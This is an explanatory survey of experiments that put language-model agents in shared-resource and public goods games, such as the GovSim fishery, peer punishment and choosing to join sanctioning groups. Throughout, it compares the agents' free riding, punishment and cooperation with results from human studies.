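# Sanctions, taxes and constitutions made by language-model agents

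## Shared resources, free riding and what counts as an institution

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model, asks it what to do, carries out the answer and reports the result back to the model. Since about 2024, researchers have placed groups of these agents in games that economists designed for people. In these games, everyone does well if all players hold back, but each player does even better by not holding back while the others do. More recently, researchers have given the agents ways to govern themselves, such as fines, votes, taxes, elected leaders and written constitutions. They want to know whether these reduce free riding and overuse of shared resources, how often agents break them or exploit them for private gain, and whether people in the same position behave as the models do.

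Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) popularized the idea that people who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding one more animal while the whole group bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 with evidence that communities can sustain such resources for a long time through monitoring, graduated sanctions and local rule-making. Work on language-model agents mostly uses Hardin's setting to test versions of Ostrom's remedies.

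### The fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used setting, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents fish a lake once a month. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles, up to that limit. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone in the group can draw on it and each withdrawal leaves less for the others. Drawing on it is called appropriation, as opposed to producing something or paying something in.

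The full lake holds 100 tons. If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 double to 100 before the next harvest, so the group can continue indefinitely, and each agent lands 120 tons over twelve months. If each takes 20, the first harvest empties the lake and no one gets any more. Smaller excesses also empty the lake, but more slowly. At 12 tons each, the first harvest leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but find only 40, so each ends with a total of about 32 tons.

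In general, the group can take up to half of the current stock without shrinking it. Piatti and colleagues call this limit the sustainability threshold. With a stock of $h$, it is the largest total catch $x$ for which $2(h - x) \geq h$, which gives $x = h/2$. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

Why would anyone take an eleventh ton? Suppose one agent does, and the other four stay at 10. The lake drops to 49 tons and recovers only to 98. To refill it, the group has to take 48 tons the next month instead of 50, which costs each agent 0.4 tons if they split the sacrifice equally. The agent that took the extra ton is 0.6 tons ahead, the other four are 0.4 tons behind, and the group has lost a ton overall. (This assumes a single lapse that nobody answers. If the others respond by taking more themselves, the extra ton may cost the taker the lake, so even a selfish agent has some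 reason for restraint if it cares about later months.)

### The public goods game

The other standard setting has no stock to manage. Each of $N$ players receives $e$ tokens and decides how many, $c_i$, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $a$ and splits it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing:

$$\text{payoff}_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{a}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad 1 < a < N$$

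With $e = 20$, $a = 1.6$ and $N = 7$, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player who gave it and 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all seven contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other six contribute everything is a free rider, and ends with about 47 tokens while the others end with about 27 each.

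In a single round, an agent earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. The temptation is weaker in the fishery because ruining the lake also hurts the agent that ruins it, but the task is harder because the agent has to work out how much fishing the lake can sustain. So when a group of models empties the lake, the cause may be greed or bad arithmetic, which need different remedies.

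### How a simulation runs

Each month in GovSim, every agent gets a prompt containing its name and occupation ("You are John, a fisherman"), the rules of the lake, a worked example of regrowth, the goal of earning as much as possible over many months, and a list of dated memories. The agent reasons in writing, then states how many tons of fish it will catch. All five agents choose privately, and the program then carries out all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, the program hands out the available tons one by one at random.

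The agents then meet in a group chat. A moderator in the role of mayor opens by announcing each agent's catch. Each speaker chooses the next one and decides whether the conversation is over. Afterwards, every agent writes a note of what to remember, such as the group's agreed limit of 10 tons per person, and the note is added to its next prompt. The underlying model's weights don't change, so any history or customs the group has exist only as text in the agents' memories.

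Two features of this design weaken the statistics. The five agents are normally copies of one model, so a group has much less variety than five people would. Runs also cost money, which helps to explain why Piatti and colleagues made only five per setting. They put a single twelve-month run at about $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices.

### The parts of an institution

An institution is a rule together with the arrangements for deciding, monitoring and enforcing it. For example, a group that limits each agent's catch to 10 tons needs a procedure for adopting the limit, such as a vote or a leader's order. It also needs a way to monitor catches and a sanction for exceeding the limit, such as a fine for each extra ton. In some experiments another agent pays a fee to impose the sanction, and in others the simulation's code deducts the fine.

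Whether the code or the agents enforce sanctions greatly affects what an experiment can show. When the code deducts a fine, an agent cannot refuse to pay and no official can choose not to collect. High compliance under those conditions is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they had to enforce the fines themselves.

Experiments also differ in how much they leave to the agents. An institution is *imposed* when the experimenter sets it, *chosen* when the agents pick it from the experimenter's menu, and *authored* when they write it themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a chosen institution, letting agents in a public goods game opt into or out of a group with the power to sanction. Other researchers have extended GovSim with elected leaders or, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026),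 executable laws. If an imposed fine reduces over-fishing, the models respond to fines, but we don't know whether they would have voted for one. An authored rule tests drafting, agreement and obedience together, so when it fails the reason can be hard to find.

By this definition, the basic version of GovSim has some elements of an institution. The mayor's announcement is a form of monitoring imposed on the agents, and the chat lets them agree on a limit. But the group has no sanction and no one to carry it out.

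### How groups fare without sanctions

In 2024, language-model agents mostly managed shared resources badly. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. Of the thirteen models in their main results, eight never sustained a resource for twelve months, and most of those eight typically exhausted it in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%).

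That often-cited figure pools three different results. In the fishery alone, both GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year in all five runs. In the pasture, GPT-4-turbo never did and GPT-4o did once. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because the agent must track two quantities, sheep and grass. Agents can also last the year while using the resource inefficiently. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents landed about 71 tons each out of a possible 120 because they fished less than the lake allowed.

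Talking helped the agents limit their use of the resource, and over-use rose by 22% when the researchers removed the chat for the four models that had any real success. The agreements they reached were somewhat fragile, though. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average take per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to cooperate. The fall in survival amounts to three runs out of fifteen, so its size is very uncertain, but the lower take and a marked rise in inequality also suggest that the newcomer did harm.

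There is decent evidence that much of the failure in 2024 was bad arithmetic. When asked on their own how much to harvest, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and their accuracy correlated with how long their groups survived ($R^2 = 0.92$). That correlation alone proves little, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. A second test gives stronger evidence. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated number of tons. They called this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?", and it lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit they had failed to calculate. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested the number and the moral appeal separately.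 They concluded that most of the gain came from the number, as explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

Silverio and colleagues also disputed the claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model trained on the reasoning of a much larger one, sustained it. An earlier reproduction by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* had largely confirmed the effect of size among the original models, but found that models with reasoning-oriented training beat general-purpose models of similar size. Explicit limits helped the older models a great deal, while the newer ones coped better without them. Reasoning does not help everywhere. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the reasoning models were the free riders.

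A third team's paper, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), repeated only the fishery, with three runs per model. All eight of the original models it re-tested passed or failed as before. Among the models new to the test, DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119 tons each, out of a possible 120. GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month.

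Curvo and colleagues then mixed the two models. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the lake survived the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents out of five, it survived in one run of three, and with three it collapsed in the first month. In the surviving groups, the GPT-4o-mini agents over-fished once, read the objections in the chat and cut back. In groups with too many of them, the lake collapsed before they could correct their harvest. This seriously limits any institution that punishes after the fact. The agents first harvest before they have exchanged any messages, so a rule or a number has to reach them before that harvest.

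The same team also replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear away, keeping the mathematics the same. Eight of eleven models lasted the year in every run, compared with three of those eleven in the fishery. The agents even discussed rotas, which they never did in the fishery. The difference is presumably because the training text contains a lot about flatmates sharing chores. It should make readers wary of general claims about "cooperative" models.

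### Newer models

These findings do not settle how current models behave, and the 2026 results are not reassuring. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lake with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each run a household that produces some electricity and draws on the reserve at night. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. It warns that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone but does not ask for cooperation, and the agents cannot communicate.

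The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and the researchers varied only how fast it refills. The group needs 11 kWh per round from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.2 kWh, agents had to cut their use or contribute more, and they mostly failed to do enough of either. At some point in the 24 rounds, 29 of 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve. Households then had to buy emergency power from the grid, 93% to 99% of it in the second half of the run.

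The groups could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how a planner acting for the whole group would behave, and how purely self-interested households would behave if they gave the next round 95% as much weight as the present one. Both kept the reserve going. Self-interested households drained it about as much as the models did only when that weight dropped to 90%, so the groups did worse than patient, self-interested households would have. The calculation considers only simple policies that never change over time, so it is more a benchmark than a proof. Missing information seems to excuse the agents less here than in the original fishery, because every agent could see the reserve level and the expected inflow, though not what the others were taking. More reasoning effort sharply reduced the shortfall for Gemini but made no significant difference for the other two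 models.

Group size is the other open question, because almost everything above concerns four or five agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish or public-spirited strategies and translate them into code. The coded strategies then played 20-round games without communicating, and received only the number of others who had cooperated in the previous round. After each set of games, simulated users compared payoffs and tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever had earned more.

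After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four in the public goods game achieved 65% of the possible range of welfare, and groups of 64 achieved 4%. In a common-pool resource game, the figures were 91% and 15%. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of public-spirited strategies, which then earned enough for others to copy them. This hardly ever happens in groups of 64. But part of the drop in the public goods game follows directly from the payoffs. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 for every group size, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. The incentive to free ride is therefore much stronger in the larger group, and the design cannot separate that from any effect of group size itself.

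Both 2026 studies mainly used developers' smaller models, usually at low reasoning effort, and neither let the agents talk. Their results are therefore a baseline from harsher conditions than GovSim's, where a group could agree on a limit. None of the three studies had people play the same game, so they don't show whether a human group would have preserved the lake or the reserve any better.

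## Individual agents paying to punish free riders

Peer punishment lets any player in a public goods game pay a fee to reduce another player's payoff, so a group can sanction its members without creating an office or holding a vote. Economists have run this experiment with people for more than 25 years, and their results are an unusually good basis for checking whether groups of language-model agents respond to an institution as people do. The experimenter normally decides whether players can punish, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose to join a group that could sanction. In one experiment on written constitutions, agents who deliberated over their own rules never proposed peer punishment.

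### How a round works

The two main model studies copy the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used with people in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. The first stage is the standard public goods game, with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. (*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same three numbers in its prompt.) The program then shows everyone the four contributions. In the second stage, each player may assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target does not learn who assigned it. Players start each round with a new 20 tokens, and the game lasts ten rounds.

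Player $i$ therefore earns

$$\text{payoff}_i = (20 - c_i) + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

where $c_i$ is the player's contribution and $p_{ij}$ is the number of points that player $i$ assigns to player $j$. A contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, so withholding it gains 0.6, and withholding all 20 gains 12. Four points take exactly those 12 tokens away, and a fifth makes free riding worse than contributing. The other three players can assign up to 30 points between them, so the group has more than enough power to deter.

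Suppose one player spends the 4 tokens to punish a free rider, who contributes everything from then on. The three players other than the free rider each gain 8 tokens a round, including the two who paid nothing, so each would rather someone else paid. As Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, punishment is itself a public good, so players can free ride on it too.

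If all players care only about their own tokens, nobody pays to punish in round ten, the last round, because no later contributions can repay the fee. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment deters nobody, and nobody contributes in round ten either. The same reasoning applies to round nine, and so on back to the first. Standard theory therefore predicts that the option to punish will have no effect.

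Punishment can also raise contributions and still leave the group poorer. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, while each punishment point subtracts 4 (1 from the buyer and 3 from the target). Each point must therefore raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens, now or later, to offset this loss.

### What people do

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000) showed that the standard prediction is badly wrong for people. They had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order across sessions. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while others changed groups every round and so could expect little benefit from reforming anyone. The prices differed from those in the version above. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round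 by 10%, and the punisher's fee rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

In the final round, players in fixed groups contributed an average of 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. Players in changing groups contributed 1.9 and 12.3. With punishment, all four players in half of the fixed groups contributed everything they had, although no one had a financial reason to fear punishment in that round.

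When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been punished. When they removed it, contributions fell at once. Much of the effect therefore came from players knowing that the others could punish. Players also punished low contributors most heavily. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings for that round. People who gave more than the average received far fewer points.

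A later paper, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), supplied the design that Herrmann and colleagues adapted and ran in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates in total. They separately examined what they called antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It occurred in every city, but its extent varied enormously and it was rare in Boston. In some other cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as they punished free riders.

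In Boston, the average contribution over all ten rounds was 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it. The average fell from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens and from 7.6 to 6.9 in Riyadh, and barely changed in Muscat (10.0 to 9.9). Across all 16 cities, contributions were about 4.3 tokens higher on average with punishment, though in five cities the change was not statistically significant. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions when punishment was allowed (a rank correlation of -0.90).

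Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the likeliest motive in most places for antisocial punishment, in which players pay to punish people who contributed more than they did. Free riders can guess that the high contributors punished them. In the pooled data, players who had received more punishment in one round engaged in more antisocial punishment in the next, but the effect was clearly significant in only seven of the 16 cities individually. Other motives could also be at work, such as wanting to earn more than the others or disliking people who make one look bad. Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 student samples, so it doesn't show whether improving a country's courts would change how its people punish.

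Alsobay and colleagues asked which features of the game determine whether punishment helps. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, number of rounds, whether players could chat, and the price of punishing. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 online participants, pairing each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not.

Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment on average. Earnings went the other way. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything, the groups' net earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, where the researchers ran each of 20 new settings 8 to 12 times per arm, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which is just short of significance. The average hides a very wide range. In the worst of those 20 settings punishment cut the score by 44%, and in the best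 it raised it by 29%. (An estimate of a 43% gain comes from the first wave, which ran each condition only once and had to pool similar ones.)

The ability to chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would be worthwhile. When the researchers scrambled that variable, their statistical model's prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important variable, whether tokens started in the private account or in the pot. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if the players could chat. The ratio between what a punisher paid and what the target lost had almost no predictive value, though Alsobay and colleagues caution that this could be a fault of the statistical model.

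Among humans, peer punishment usually raises contributions, but less where people punish contributors, and it often costs more than it brings in. A model that gained nothing from punishment would resemble students in Athens more than students in Boston.

### Six sizes of one model

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, working draft, June 2026) compares agents directly with human players. The agents run on Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open model family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each configuration had 24 groups of four agents, to match the 96 students in Herrmann and colleagues' St. Gallen data. The agents answered with only a number, without writing out any reasoning.

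In Teo's human benchmark, the final-round contribution rose by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The agents' contribution fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final round without punishment | Final round with punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | -0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
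| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | -2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | -2.32 | -0.01 | 0.01 | -0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | -1.97 | 0.54 | -0.54 | -0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | -2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | -0.51 | -0.25 | -0.30 | 0.04 |

Agents and people respond differently to punishment partly because they behave differently without it. Human contributions decline round by round (by 0.91 tokens a round in St. Gallen), and much of the benefit of punishment comes from preventing that decline. The agents' contributions stay flat or rise slightly, so there is no decline to prevent. The agents could still have contributed between 4 and 12 tokens more, but punishment did not raise contributions for any of the six sizes. The losses are small, and Teo gives no margin of error for them, so it is safer to conclude only that punishment did not help than that it did harm.

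Teo measured whom the agents punished with a targeting slope, regressing the punishment each agent received on what that agent had contributed. A positive slope means that agents who contributed more received more punishment. The slope is clearly positive for three of the six model sizes and close to zero for two, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people in Boston or Zurich do. The slope shows no trend with model size. The measure differs a little from Herrmann and colleagues' definition, which compares the target's contribution with the punisher's own.

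The retaliation correlation, between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next, stays close to zero. Teo infers that the agents' antisocial punishment is a reflex rather than revenge, and adds that it is already present in round 1, before any agent has been punished. That pattern is present in round 1 for the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models, but the 7 billion parameter model has a slope of -0.54 in that round, so its first punishments went to low contributors and it began punishing antisocially only later.

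The retaliation result has a more basic problem, which is that the agents may never have been told they were punished. An agent's only information about earlier rounds is what its prompt contains, and Teo prints the prompts in full. The prompt that offers punishment gives the current round's contributions and the price of a point, but it does not mention earlier rounds or any punishment the agent has received. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not have retaliated, and a correlation near zero was the only possible result. The same prompt also doesn't explain what the pot does, so a model that reads only that "Member A" put in 14 and "Member B" put in 8 cannot tell which of them helped the group.

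The contribution prompts have a matching gap, because they explain the pot but never say that the other agents can punish. At best, an agent could infer this from a drop in the earnings listed in its history, if that figure includes the deductions. So the agents may not have known about the threat that immediately raised human contributions in Fehr and Gächter's sessions. This seems a serious limit on the comparison, since we can't tell whether the models would ignore a threat of punishment or never received one.

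Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" affected contributions, by keeping the payoffs the same and calling the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or punishment in the prompt. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions across the four sizes tested, and "punishment" produced the highest final-round contributions in three of them. Teo concludes that the economic cost of the sanction, not the connotations of the word, depresses contributions.

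The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the test never changed the cost. The label did affect contributions, but not in a consistent direction. For the 14-billion-parameter model, final-round contributions ranged from 5.92 tokens under "points" to 10.70 under "punishment". That gap is more than twice the loss that Teo attributes to the sanction. Under "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did with no sanction.

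Teo cautions that the targeting slopes need replication, because they change direction with size and move substantially with the wording. Teo also notes that the total amount of punishment is a lower bound, because the software that reads the agents' replies records an unreadable reply as zero punishment. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but if the failures are random, they would pull both towards zero.

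### Twelve models against human benchmarks

In August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reported a larger comparison. It ran twelve open models through five classic experiments, including the public goods game with and without punishment. The group size, endowment and prices were the same as above, with 30 runs per model in the basic version. A version of DeepSeek-R1 did not complete enough runs of this game, leaving eleven models.

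The study's strength is that it defines in advance what counts as behaving like people. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages, and a small or noisy sample can easily fail to show a difference that exists. An equivalence test requires evidence that the averages are close. Bin Tareaf counts a model as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap between its average and the human one lies within a fixed margin. For contributions, the margin is a tenth of the endowment, or 2 tokens either way. Bin Tareaf deposited the margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

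The human benchmarks are contributions of 50% of the endowment in round 1 and 15% in round 10. Eight of the eleven models passed in round 1, and none passed in round 10. Seven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, including Llama 3.1, which rose from 55% of the endowment to 97%. Three contributed the same amount, and only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15% to nothing. In the same environment, the contributions of a simple program that matches what others give fell from 48% to 7%, so the game can produce a human-like decline.

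Even the agreement in round 1 is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares only averages. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in round 1 of every run, and half is the obvious number to pick out of 20. People average about half because some give everything, some give nothing and the rest give amounts in between. Teo compared whole distributions in the Qwen 2.5 data, averaged over the ten rounds, and found a large mismatch with the St. Gallen students at every model size.

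When Bin Tareaf added punishment, final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared. The largest fall was 53% of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens, far beyond anything in Teo's data. Across the eleven models, those that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions (a rank correlation of -0.84).

The typical model paid to punish in 97% of its runs and spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Each token spent did 3 tokens of damage, so the spending and damage together destroyed about 10 tokens per agent per round. Full cooperation would add only 12, so punishment would have used up most of the gain even if it had led to full contributions.

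Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never paid to punish, and theirs were the only contributions that never changed. Bin Tareaf treats this as support for the link between punishing and collapse. It may be, but their groups had no free riders to punish, since every Qwen3-8B agent contributed everything and every Qwen3-14B agent contributed half. When a model's agents contribute different amounts, they have more reason to punish, and their contributions may also be less stable for other reasons. The correlation can't rule this out with eleven models, several of them from the same family.

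Small changes in presentation also shift the results. Laying out the agent's description as a table instead of a sentence raised one model's contributions by 21% of the endowment, although it added no information about the game. Bin Tareaf notes other limits: all the models fit on one consumer graphics card, most participants in the human benchmarks were Western students, and the punishment benchmark comes only from Fehr and Gächter's experiment. We can't tell from this study or Teo's how the leading models of 2026 would behave. Neither study let the agents chat, and chat was the condition that did most to make punishment worthwhile for people.

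### Why contributions fail to rise

One possible explanation is that the agents do not learn within a game. Teo proposes this for the game without punishment, but attributes the punishment results to the sanction itself. On this account, a model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of contribution that fits it and stays there. There is decent evidence for part of this. When Teo told the 32 billion model what the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by roughly half a token or more for each token of theirs, about as much as people do. Yet over ten rounds of play, the agents' contributions showed nothing like the decline seen in people's. Telling the agents that a round was the last generally made no difference.

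A failure to learn could explain why the agents gain nothing from punishment, but not why some of Bin Tareaf's models lost up to half of the endowment. An agent that ignores what happens in the game should contribute the same amount with or without punishment, so something about being in a game with punishment changed what those agents did. It also isn't clear that learning is what the agents lack. Students raised their contributions as soon as they heard that others could punish, which takes some foresight but no experience of punishment.

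Badly aimed punishment doesn't explain Teo's figures well. If contributing attracts punishment, contributing less is a sensible response, and this seems to be roughly what happens in Athens and Riyadh. But in Teo's figures, the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest loss of all, and its punishment was unrelated to what the targets had contributed. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors and still gained nothing. So contributions can fall without mistargeting, and good targeting isn't enough to raise them, at least among these six models and with prompts that may have hidden the threat.

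Teo favours the remaining explanation, the cost of the sanction. The fee can't directly limit contributions, since every round begins with a fresh 20 tokens. It could only reduce them through the agent's record of its earnings. An agent that contributes 12 tokens and sees its earnings drop, because it bought points or because others bought points against it, might conclude that contributing isn't worthwhile. This is plausible and would fit Bin Tareaf's finding that heavy punishers collapse furthest. However, both studies used a single price, so neither shows how contributions respond to changes in price.

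An experiment on a different game suggests that models may pay for more punishment than people do partly because the price affects their choices less. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, running on four models, with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then pay between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price went up. The models punished far more often than people did, even when the split was 16 to 14, and the price generally affected their choices less. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more like people than the other two models did.

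This makes heavy spending in the public goods game less surprising. It also counts against the idea that models in general can't tell whom to punish, because they punished unequal splits and largely left equal ones alone. However, the prompt described the whole situation, and the punisher was a bystander with no contribution of its own to adjust, so the results don't show how an agent reacts to being punished.

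The explanations disagree about that reaction, which the -0.84 correlation doesn't show. The correlation compares whole models, so it would look the same if low contributions provoked the punishment instead of resulting from it. Herrmann and colleagues tested the reaction more directly in people, by checking what players who were punished for contributing less than their group's average did in the next round. These players contributed more in all but one of the 16 cities, and the increase was significant in 11.

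Bin Tareaf has released the transcripts of the runs, so someone could apply the same test to the agents. If agents cut their contributions after being punished for giving a lot, that would point to mistargeting. If they also cut them after merely paying to punish others, the fee would be a more likely cause. Properly separating the two explanations would take new runs that vary the punisher's fee and the target's loss independently. The prompts would also have to tell every agent, before its first contribution, that the others can punish it.

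## Choosing to join a group that can sanction

In the experiments above, players could not leave a group that allowed punishment. In another design, every player chooses at the start of each round between a sanctioning group, whose members can pay to reward or punish each other, and a sanction-free group. Players share only in the pot of the group they have joined. Members of the sanctioning group can therefore punish only players who chose to join it, and free riders can always avoid punishment by joining the sanction-free group.

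Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran this experiment with people and published it in *Science* in 2006 as *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*. In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a smaller version with language-model agents. Their prompts described the sanctions before every contribution and listed any punishment the agent had recently received, whereas Teo's agents may never have been shown the threat of punishment.

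### What the choice is worth

In both versions, each group plays the standard public goods game, with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then receives another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group can spend these to reward or punish each other, while everyone else keeps them. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 token to the recipient's earnings, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target's.

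If everyone contributes everything and nobody sanctions, each player earns 1.6 × 20 = 32 tokens from the pot and keeps the extra 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each earns 20 + 20 = 40. Group size doesn't change either total, but it does change how much a player gains by free riding. In a group of seven, a player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains about 15.4. Six punishment tokens take away 18, so a free rider ends up worse off if each of the other six members assigns one.

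A reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. Average earnings per round are therefore

$$\bar{\pi} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average contribution and $\bar{p}$ is the average number of punishment tokens that each player hands out. Rewards drop out completely. If we know what players contributed and what they earned, we can estimate how much they punished.

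Under the formula, a player alone in a group profits from contributing, because 20 tokens put into the pot come back as 32. The human version avoids this by giving a lone player 40 tokens and no decisions. The agents' prompts contain no such exception, and in round 14 one agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview argued for contributing everything partly because it would earn 52 tokens even if nobody else joined.

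### How people came to join

The 2006 experiment had 84 participants in seven populations of 12, who played 30 rounds. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that only 37% of them chose the sanctioning group in the first round. On average, members of that group contributed more than members of the other group (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4). By the formula above, contributions of 12.7 tokens should have earned each member 47.6 tokens, so members must have handed out about 2.4 punishment tokens each. Free riders earned 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the other group.

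Cooperation started with the roughly 13% of all participants who joined the sanctioning group at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish. Meanwhile, free riders in the other group had fewer and fewer contributors to exploit. From round 5 on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it, and people moved into the sanctioning group. By the last round, 93% of participants were in it and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while the rest contributed nothing.

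Part of this could be because cooperative people chose the same group. But people also changed their behavior after moving. When participants switched into the sanctioning group, 80% raised their contribution from one round to the next, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Most newcomers (63%) also started punishing immediately, although leaving that to others would have earned them more. Punishing cost less as free riders became rare. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't.

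Participants handed out an average of 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token over the whole game. The punishments, rather than the rewards, seem to have raised contributions. Each punishment token a member received was associated with a rise of 0.44 tokens in that member's next contribution, while rewards were associated with a slight fall that was not statistically significant.

Gürerk tested this more directly with another 168 people, who chose between a group without sanctions and a group that allowed either only rewards or only punishments. In round one, 76% of those offered the reward-only group joined it. Its members' contributions fell from 11.5 tokens in the first half of the game to 8.6 in the second, and 60% of them were free riding in the last round, even though each reward token was worth three to whoever received it, judging by the maximum payoff Gürerk gives. Only 31%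 of those offered the punishment-only group joined it at first, but by the last round 88 of 96 were in it. Of those 88, 87 contributed all 20 tokens and the other contributed 19.

Gürerk's explanation is that members have to keep rewarding people who already contribute, but rarely need to punish anyone once the threat of punishment is credible.

In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). Five laboratories met all three preregistered criteria, which covered membership, contributions and earnings in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than people outside it, and in Oxford only 64% of people ended up in the group.

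The early reluctance to join did not replicate. Between 53% and 69% of participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round, depending on the laboratory. Joining did not guarantee cooperation either. In Valencia, 92% had joined by the last round, but they contributed only 10.7 tokens on average.

### The same choice for language-model agents

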